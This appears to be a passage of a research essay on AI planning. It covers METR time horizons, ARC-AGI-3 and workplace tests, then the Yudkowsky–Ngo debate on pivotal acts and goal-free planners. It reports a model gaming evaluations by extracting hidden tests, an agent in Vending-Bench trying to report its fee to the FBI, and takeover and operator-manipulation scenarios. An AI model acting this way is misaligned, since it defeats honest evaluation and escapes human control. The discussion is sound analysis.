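| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The first treats cheating as evidence that the model couldn't do the task, but the model might have succeeded without cheating. The second credits the model with work it didn't do. The third leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its interval is very wide. Based on other tests and the general trend, METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

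Cheating can take skilled planning. A model that works out how its work will be scored, finds the hidden tests and extracts them has carried out a plan with several steps. It pursued a high score instead of software that works, much like the simulated robots that found flaws in their scoring models.

### Why long tasks fail

In 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. A simple model explains why this is hard. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

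P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's 50% horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time. Each additional h of work halves its chance of success, as with radioactive decay. Its chance is 80% on tasks of length h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, and 99% of tasks that take 14 minutes. An employer who needs near-certain success would find the agent much less useful than they might expect from its 16-hour horizon.

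The model fits METR's early data fairly well on average, but it doesn't fit individual tasks. Using an earlier set of tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among the tasks in that set that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent that tried each task six times would get the same result every time on only 3% of them. Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks therefore seem to have come from something specific it couldn't do, which trying again wouldn't fix.

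An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better than the simple model implies. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If it notices every failed step and tries that step once more, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The agent then completes the task with probability 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

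Recovery is less effective under other assumptions:

| What the agent can do about a failed step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| Notices half of its failures and retries those steps once | 59% |
| Retries every failed step once, but half of failures are on steps it can't do at all | 59% |
| Retries every failed step once, except on five steps where a mistake is permanent | 75% |
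| Retries every failed step once | 95% |

Recovery matters even more in longer tasks. Without it, the agent has an even chance of completing about 14 steps, compared with about 277 if it can retry once after every failure. A modest improvement in noticing errors could therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon many times over, even if the agent gets no better at any single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. Ord noted that people's success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors.

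### Games without instructions

METR's agents begin with a clear description of what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, instead consists of turn-based puzzle games that the player has never seen and that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The games require very little knowledge of the world, so a model gains little from its training on large amounts of text.

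A system scores well by completing levels in few actions compared with people. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the system's number of actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Trying everything is therefore a poor strategy, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that the system completed 60% of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

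ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the harness compresses long histories so that they still fit. The results depended greatly on which one it used:

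| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With more reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions to solve each game, which made the runs cheaper. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers.

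The model and the games were the same in both cases, so memory must account for most of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports similar evidence from an earlier experiment. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. A model that has to work out the rules again every few moves will look like a bad planner even if it plans well with the information it has.

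Critics quoted by Live Science argue that the 99.9% score is unsuitable for ranking models because other developers can't use OpenAI's memory features. This is a good reason to use the 62.7% score when comparing Astra with its rivals. But people playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the 99.9% score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with humans.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. Astra thus built an explicit world model by acting, and then used it to choose its actions. However, all the games are deterministic, so a rule that Astra has learned keeps working. They are also closed, so nothing outside the puzzle can interfere. ARC Prize says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

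### Open-ended work

Running a business takes sustained work, even though no single decision is hard. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the startup Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with about $2,200 on average from a starting balance of $500, while a human who tried it once ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some forgot their orders or wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

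These breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's memory filled up, so that doesn't explain them. The models mostly ran the vending machine well, so the task tests persistence more than knowledge or search. The models are now old, and the human baseline is very weak because it is one attempt by one person.

Research also requires deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents carried out the long technical work, doing all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges might have been harder to satisfy because they had already answered the questions in their own way.

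METR found something similar in November 2026, when it updated its time horizons with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but it is much harder to check its choice of research direction this way. This may explain why models plan better towards some outcomes than others.

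### Time horizons in real workplaces

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do at their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's horizons imply. Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 88% of three-hour tasks and 77% of six-hour ones. If we take the middle of each range, OpenAI's figures for October imply a 50% horizon of between 2.7 and 4 hours under the same model.

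In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support him on both points. The horizon they imply roughly doubled between March and October, whereas METR's trends since 2023 and since 2024 would have multiplied it by three to five. But researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, and OpenAI's success rates would then understate the progress. The two measures also cover different kinds of work. METR has said since 2025 that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the mistake is mainly in reading its chart as a forecast for all work.

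An agent's success may depend less on the length of a task than on its type. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single time horizon doesn't show these differences, and someone planning to use an agent for every stage of a project needs to know which stage it does worst.

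Models have also done poorly in tests by outside organisations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test covering 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. The Turkish news site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and that every model scored zero in law.

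Part of this shortfall had nothing to do with planning. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would rank first if the three fields where the filters intervened were excluded. Finance tasks also required the agent to find the right information among thousands of files, so an agent might have failed because it didn't know the workplace well enough. Concluding that people are better planners would also require knowing how many of these tasks a professional could finish in the eight hours the agents had.

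### Time, tools and cost

A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task, information, tools and budget. METR comes fairly close on the first three, since its human testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The budgets differ, because METR asks people to finish as quickly as possible but limits agents by the amount of text they process. METR also calculates human times only from successful attempts, which makes a task that many people fail look easier than it is.

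ARC-AGI-3 compares people and AI systems only by the number of actions they take. A model can reason for as long as its settings allow before each action, so taking fewer actions than a person doesn't mean that it used less time or money. Counting only actions is appropriate when an agent can't undo its mistakes and should think for a long time to save even one action. It is less appropriate in fast-moving situations, where the agent doesn't have time to think for that long.

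Ranking two AI systems by cost per completed task, rather than by the share of tasks they complete, can reverse their order, and perhaps the order of AI systems and people. In GDPx, Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per attempted task, or about $430 per completed task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed slightly fewer tasks, 10.9%, but cost only $16.29 per attempt, or about $150 per completed task. A day of a lawyer's or chip designer's time usually costs more than either. But the systems save money only if someone can cheaply tell the successful attempts from the failures, and they save nothing in fields such as law, where no attempt succeeded, whatever it cost.

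Researchers can control for these differences by fixing the task and the human working time and varying only the AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two models and did not measure how people would do alone. Adding a group without AI and a group of agents without people would allow humans and AI to be compared on equal terms.

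## What a pivotal act would demand of a system

The tests of forecasting and planning described so far mostly use tasks that skilled people can already do. Yudkowsky has argued that avoiding an AI catastrophe will require something no person can do. He calls it a pivotal act, an action that changes the strategic situation enough that later, less careful builders of AI can no longer cause a catastrophe. If he is right, someone will have to build a system with superhuman abilities and keep enough control of it to use it.

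### A deliberately narrow term

Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts on Arbital as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this definition and suggests that few people have read it. Most people seem to have picked up the term from context after Yudkowsky's conversations with other researchers were published in 2021.

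The definition is narrow because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it. Someone could call a paper on job losses among lorry drivers pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start AI arms races. He counts only events that change the odds drastically. Raising the chance of a good future from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not.

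A pivotal act doesn't have to remove the danger by itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI designs a device that scans human brains, and the AI's builders use the device to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to work out how to make AI safe, but each could do 2,500 years of work in three months.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed pivotal acts in September 2021, in a written conversation about how hard it will be to align advanced AI, which means getting it to do what its builders intend. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two. Near the start, Yudkowsky gave an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can learn and reason across as many domains as people can. It has roughly these steps:

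1. Once someone can build AGI and scale it up to a dangerous level, only a few actors will have it for between three months and two years.
2. After that, so many actors will have it that one of them will scale up an unsafe system and destroy the world.
3. Someone must therefore use the time to do something that prevents this.
4. Nothing that people could do without superintelligence would be enough.
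5. The act must therefore use an AGI with superhuman abilities, and its builders must have aligned it well enough that it doesn't kill everyone.

His example was to build self-replicating machines the size of molecules and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI. He said he didn't plan to do this. The example was meant to show how much power the act would need and how far it would be from anything politicians would now accept. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't name it. In 2022 he called melting the GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required, but nobody else can check the size of the overestimate without knowing what the easier act is.

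Yudkowsky asked summarisers of the conversation to report his replies to particular points instead of announcing his main idea, because what he stresses depends on what the other person doubts. The five steps are therefore one argument he gave to one person, and he may have other reasons for the conclusion.

### How long a lead would last

Step 1 depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, predicts that AI will gradually get better at improving itself, by doing research much as humans do. He expects that by the time any system can build molecular machines, others will have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. On this view, the first actor with such a system would have rivals who were almost as advanced.

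In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave a reason to expect few sudden jumps, which was that people can do whatever an AI system can't yet do, and this smooths out the system's effects. Yudkowsky replied that human history contains at least one threshold, which had something to do with communication or culture, and that the history of AI will probably contain some too.

The steady growth in time horizons fits Ngo's view better. But steady progress in one ability can produce a fairly abrupt change in what a system can do. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, an agent went from usually failing to nearly always succeeding once it could notice and retry its failed steps.

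Gradual progress can also be fast. Christiano thinks AI could go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it within years, possibly months. If he is right, careful builders might never be far ahead and would still have little time.

### How the risk adds up

Even critics of the argument often accept something like step 2. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who rejects the conclusion, agrees in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that does.

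Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Now suppose better safety methods halve each project's risk, and a demonstration of the danger persuades two of the five to stop. The chance rises to 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. Together, these measures cut the two-year risk from 65% to 26%, though neither eliminates it.

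Christiano says that the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". He thinks that looking for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future. In the kind of progress he has in mind, aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

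The same calculation also helps Yudkowsky's argument. If the three remaining projects each keep a 5% risk per year, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21. Gradual measures therefore have to keep lowering the risk or stay in place until something else ends it. Step 3 still holds in a weaker form, in which people must eventually bring the yearly risk close to zero but can do so through many actions over many years.

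### Critch's case against intending such an act

Critch opposes the idea that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He has met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated this. He argues that merely intending to do it would cause harm long before anyone could carry it out.

A company planning a pivotal act would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions wouldn't want to work with it. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If the team ever had powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Rival companies would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety, and race harder.

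Critch also thinks the plan doesn't follow from the danger. A company that has AGI doesn't have to use it against its competitors. Before it builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral and influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch accepts that humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning them.

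*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes how several states and companies could divide the work. Some might design and build the pulse emitters, and others might install them in their own territory. The outcome could be pivotal without any single institution performing a pivotal act. This requires solving many coordination problems, so Critch doesn't predict that it will succeed, but he considers it safer and more practical than leaving everything to one institution.

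A commenter under the same post, who thinks a pivotal act will very likely be necessary, objects that a "safer" approach can mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster itself or one that makes a disaster less likely overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that tests might cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a rule that slows down the most careful AGI project may prevent that project from causing a catastrophe but give a careless project time to cause one.

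This reply is strongest if one careful group has a short lead, as in step 1. It is weaker if the careful groups can also slow the others down, which Critch's process is meant to achieve.

The dispute also affects how capable the AI would have to be. A commenter on Critch's first post points out that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone with unlimited technology or unlimited political power could do without the other, but any realistic plan needs some of both. A group of governments could inspect data centres and seize chips under their own laws, whereas a company acting alone would need machines that could do it against everyone's will.

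### What people could do themselves

Yudkowsky's reason for step 4 is that if the act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, and he knows of no such act. But people sometimes don't do things they could do, because too few of them see the need. A shock or a convincing demonstration can change that without making anyone more capable.

Ngo suggested two acts of this kind. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to find arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would frighten the most important decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work is not politically feasible, given how countries have behaved, and that feasible monitoring would fail once the know-how had spread.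 He added that AI would do little of the work in this plan, so one could ask why people weren't doing it already. He objected to the second suggestion because sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

His second reply is too quick. A system that breaks into a test network in front of a minister may change the minister's mind without any model of how the minister thinks. Manipulation is a danger when the system chooses its words for their effect on the listener, but a demonstration can persuade because it is true and easy to repeat. The demonstration may still fail to persuade enough people.

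A coordinated slowdown would challenge step 4 more directly, because people would achieve by agreement what Yudkowsky expects to require a machine. The strength of the challenge depends on the agreement's terms. In 2022 he argued that restraint by the powerful actors only postpones the danger, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. To meet this objection, an agreement would have to bind everyone who might soon be able to build AGI, remain effective as chips and algorithms improve, and let each party check on the others. A temporary pause by the leading companies wouldn't meet these conditions, but it could gain time for alignment research and would be evidence that competitors can hold back together.

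Christiano is not very hopeful about such agreements either. He notes that countries have often failed at such coordination even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was smaller, and that the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence further. But he still thinks a successful policy is much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances would suggest. He also thinks the forceful alternative is harder than it looks. A company able to take away the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. States would therefore see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly, so the system would have to defeat governments as well as destroy chips.

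Step 4 also doesn't distinguish between what people can't carry out and what they can't think of. An amateur can beat a grandmaster by playing a strong chess program's moves, even though she could never have found them herself. Similarly, there might be a plan for preventing catastrophe that people could follow but haven't discovered. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would ask why any such plan was hard to invent, and that he would consider the system very dangerous if inventing the plan required it to understand many complicated things about the world. He may be right, but his objection is about the plan's safety. Superhuman planning might still be enough, with ordinary people and machines carrying out the plan.

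### Whether a weak act would be enough

Christiano was partly replying to *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky claims that no weak pivotal act exists. In a weak act, an AI too limited to be dangerous would still be able to prevent every other AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky argues that other AI builders don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as you are, so anything that can stop them must be able to do things you couldn't have worked out yourself. He adds that people have looked for a weak act and haven't found one.

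How much the failed search proves depends on how thorough it was. The commenter who defended pivotal acts against Critch wrote that there "hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate about pathways". If that is right, the failure is only modest evidence that there is nothing to find.

The narrow definition also makes weak acts harder to find. A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that the term creates an artificial gap in the range of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Suppose ten modest measures would each raise the chance of a good outcome by 4 percentage points. If they worked independently, they would add 40 points together, but someone looking for a pivotal act would reject every one of them. If all ten rely on the same political goodwill, they may all fail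 together.

It is also unclear how far above human ability the system would have to be. Yudkowsky told Ngo it would need to be noticeably better than a human at engineering molecular machines, and that he couldn't think of anything decisive to do with a mind barely smarter than a human, apart from building a safe AI. His example of the fifty researchers shows that a large advantage can come from speed instead of better judgment, but somebody would first have to build the scanner, which is far beyond present engineering.

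### What forecasting and planning would each contribute

Better forecasts on their own would help people choose among the plans they already have. Suppose they know of four ways to prevent a catastrophe, with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% chances of success. A perfect forecaster would tell them to try the fourth, which would still fail nine times out of ten.

Most new plans won't work, so they are of little use without good forecasts. The rarer good plans are, the more accurate the forecasts must be. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 would succeed, and a forecaster approves 90% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones. The forecaster then approves 9 good plans and about 50 bad ones, so an approved plan has only a 15% chance of working. To raise this to 90%, the forecaster would have to cut its approval rate for bad plans to 0.1%.

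In most projects, people can make up for poor forecasts through trial and error. Yudkowsky argues that this isn't possible for a pivotal act, since nobody would get 1,000 failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs before others noticed. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before then. Engineers could also test many parts of a pivotal act beforehand, such as a brain scanner on animals or a chip-destroying machine in a sealed laboratory, but they couldn't rehearse how governments would react.

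How accurate an agent's forecasts must be also depends on the act. If machines are released into the open air, their designer has to foresee the many conditions they would meet, which is one reason Yudkowsky thinks melting GPUs is not the easiest act to align. The designer of a device that works in one room only has to foresee the conditions in that room. An agent can therefore manage with less accurate forecasts by choosing a more predictable act.

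Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, pointed out that a plan that reliably steers history must have ways of correcting its course, and that it is easier to respond to problems as they arise than to foresee them all. An agent that acts and then replans can make these corrections as it goes. An adviser has to include instructions for every important surprise in its plan, unless people can consult it every day and events move slowly enough for them to ask.

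Thinking alone cannot supply information that nobody has collected. Two designs for a molecular machine may fit all the existing data equally well but behave differently once built. Yudkowsky told Ngo that many kinds of science require an AI to think up experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between such possibilities. Someone must then run the experiment, which can be slow if it depends on cells growing or materials aging.

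A plan also needs people or machines that can carry it out. Yudkowsky remarked that asking someone in the 16th century for a single mRNA vaccine would not be much easier than asking for a million. Even with perfect instructions, a 16th-century doctor would have to make tools, use them to build equipment, and use the equipment to produce purified chemicals. Christiano expects AI to complete impressive technological projects by combining skills it learned on smaller tasks, within large collaborations that at first include many humans. The superhuman ability might then belong to the whole project rather than to any single system in it.

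### Six candidate systems

Much of the 2021 conversation was about whether a limited system could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky was keenest on a theorem prover, and thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman one that wasn't agentic. He said that if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of one difficult theorem, such a prover would offer a plausible way to save the world. But nobody knows of a real pivotal act that requires only proofs. Yudkowsky also said that a system that learns from scientific data it had no part in producing, such as results from a particle collider, might be less dangerous than one that runs experiments, but he knew of no pivotal act that needs only this ability.

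A system that designs molecular machines could do much more. Ngo asked how this differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky replied that if the two tasks required the same kinds of thinking, people might safely use a successor to AlphaFold to build the machines. He doubted that the tasks were that similar, but he counted a system that could design the machines without ever learning about humans among the more plausible miracles to hope for.

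Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about using AI to do alignment research. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at alignment research before it became superhuman at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that the work would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail, which he considers more dangerous than engineering molecular machines. He also doubts that people could check the results. Christiano argues that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field.

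The recent tests in which experts rejected research done by language models slightly support Christiano's view. But the experts could see those failures. Reviewers might miss a flaw in a proposal cleverer than anything they could have written, especially if the system had learned to produce work that looks good to them.

Ngo also argued that AI would surpass weak human scientists before it became generally intelligent, and that it would be strange if its progress then stopped in the narrow range between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without general intelligence would stall below even the weak scientists. Agents that can do all the engineering for a research paper seem to have passed that level, which counts against his view unless they are already generally intelligent.

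The table compares the candidates. "Present evidence" refers to results described in earlier sections, apart from AlphaFold 2.

| System | What must be superhuman | Act claimed for it | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Predicting the effects of large actions that nobody has tried | None that Yudkowsky knows of | About level with the best humans on short-term questions, but probably worse than them on conditional ones |
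| Theorem prover | Search for proofs | None known; Yudkowsky would make it a priority if someone found one | AI progress in mathematics exceeded forecasters' expectations in 2026 |
| Engineering designer | Search for designs and prediction of how they behave | Melting GPUs (Yudkowsky, to indicate the power needed); a brain scanner (Yudkowsky) | AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures; the best agent completed 12% of professional tasks in a test that included chip design |
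| Automated alignment researcher | Search for ideas and experiments; prediction of how new AI systems behave | A breakthrough in alignment (Ngo); many smaller advances (Christiano, who rejects the term "pivotal act") | Agents do the engineering, but experts rejected their results in small studies |
| Adviser whose plans humans carry out | Search for plans; prediction of how people and institutions respond | Helping to monitor AGI projects or to convince leaders of the danger (Ngo) | In a strategy game, advice from some models helped and advice from another did harm |
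| Autonomous agent | The same as the adviser, plus carrying out the plan and correcting it | Shutting down other projects by force (people Critch has met) | A 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on self-contained tasks, but much lower success on real research |

The alignment researcher might succeed without performing a pivotal act. A method for building safe AI prevents harm only from systems built with it. Careless builders would have a reason to adopt it if it made systems cheaper or more capable. But if it made systems slower or more expensive, someone would still have to persuade or force those builders to adopt it, which would again require one of the other acts.

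If step 4 is right, extending METR's trend can't show how far the autonomous agent has to go, because the trend measures tasks by how long they take people, and no person could complete a pivotal act in any length of time. The trend can give estimates for long tasks that people can complete. For example, eight more doublings would raise a 16-hour horizon to about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work, and would take about two years at the rate METR measured from 2024 onwards.

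## Whether superhuman plans can come from a system that pursues no goals

If a system could produce superhuman plans without pursuing any outcome of its own, getting such plans for people to carry out would be much safer. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 conversation discussing how likely such a system is.

Ngo thought people could plausibly build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is less inclined to act on what it knows. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. He noted that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, whereas developers train AI on tasks such as predicting text. Humans may seek power because of that history rather than because they are intelligent.

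Yudkowsky replied that solving a hard problem means searching for an input, such as a design or a plan, whose result gets a high score. He thinks a machine that can do this for one hard problem will be close to doing it for others, just as a machine that can drive red cars can very nearly drive blue ones. Calling a problem "intellectual" doesn't make the machine safe, because every answer it gives has effects in the world.

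### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky made his case in replies to particular questions. Put together, they give roughly this argument:

1. Plans for things that people can't do are very rare among possible plans, so finding one takes a powerful search for high-scoring results.
2. The abilities behind such a search are general, so they also work on dangerous problems.
3. Present methods of training tend to find general abilities before they find narrow substitutes.
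4. A small change can turn a system with these abilities into one that pursues outcomes in the real world.
5. By default, the first system that can produce such plans will therefore be close to a dangerous agent.

The words "by default" matter, because Yudkowsky says his view rules out very little in principle. He thinks someone with enough knowledge could build a machine that drives only red cars, but he doesn't expect training to produce that machine first.

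Ngo tested step 1 with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which can recognise a mouse without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky accepted the example but pointed out that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also has to find movements that catch the mouse. Ngo then asked why a planner couldn't pick out plans the way the cortex picks out objects. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet, since a plan is a route to an outcome and anything that selects good plans selects by outcome. He is right about plans, but this makes step 1 true almost by definition. A chess program also selects by outcome and is harmless, so the argument depends on the later steps.

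The best evidence for step 2 is the human brain. Evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but the brains that resulted also made physics and nuclear power stations possible. GPT-3 is further evidence, because it learned many skills from training only to predict text. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each domain. Evidence against step 2 includes chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding, which all turned out to need far less general intelligence than people had expected.

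Yudkowsky and Ngo each suspected the other of a bias. Yudkowsky thinks that people who don't know what a task involves imagine that the abilities it requires are easier to separate than they are. Ngo thinks that people who don't know how abilities work lump them together because they occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens too. For example, someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see must also be able to hear. Since both biases are real, one can't tell which way to correct without knowing more about the abilities.

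Ngo also questioned what the human case shows. Human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees, and the two species separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned the brain. He therefore attributes most of the gap between them to a range of small adaptations and to culture, which lets each generation build on the last. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they shouldn't get a sudden boost from it later. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the exchange, suggested that sudden gains could instead come from making fewer mistakes per step, which can make a mind much better at long chains of reasoning, as in the earlier example of an agent that retries its failed steps.

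Step 3 depends on what developers train for. Ngo imagined a system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It would be excellent at interpreting data but would forget what it was doing after a week, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) had then handled about 4,000. He considered a limit on memory a sensible precaution, but not enough to make a system safe.

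Since then, commercial pressure has turned out to be a bigger problem for Ngo's proposal than accidental generalisation. Agents that can work for a long time are worth more, so developers train for this ability, and the time horizons METR measures have risen steeply. It may be possible to build an AI that is brilliant at science but can't work for long, though few companies would want to leave it that way.

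For step 4, Ngo described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan, whether or not the situation is real. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system is possible and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. If someone gave it a description of the real world, it would plan for the real world with no change to the planner itself. Soares, the moderator, pointed out that the planner would only describe plans, whereas an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky answered that a single line of code could connect the two.

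This reply concerns what the system could do, but Ngo's claim was about what it is inclined to do. In the tests of goal-directedness described earlier, models also differed in how fully they used their abilities. So a planner that needs only one more line of code to become an agent isn't an agent until somebody adds that line. That should reassure a careful builder, but it offers little protection if there are many builders, because companies routinely connect language models to tools that let them act.

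Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs molecular machines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how to kill its operators. The percentage is a poor guide to safety, since a system that thinks for the equivalent of 1,000 hours would spend ten of them on manipulation.

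### Danger in the plan itself

Yudkowsky also claimed that a planner could be dangerous even if it wanted nothing, because the danger comes from the task and from how strongly the planner searches for ways to do it. He imagined a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If killing its programmers leads to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them.

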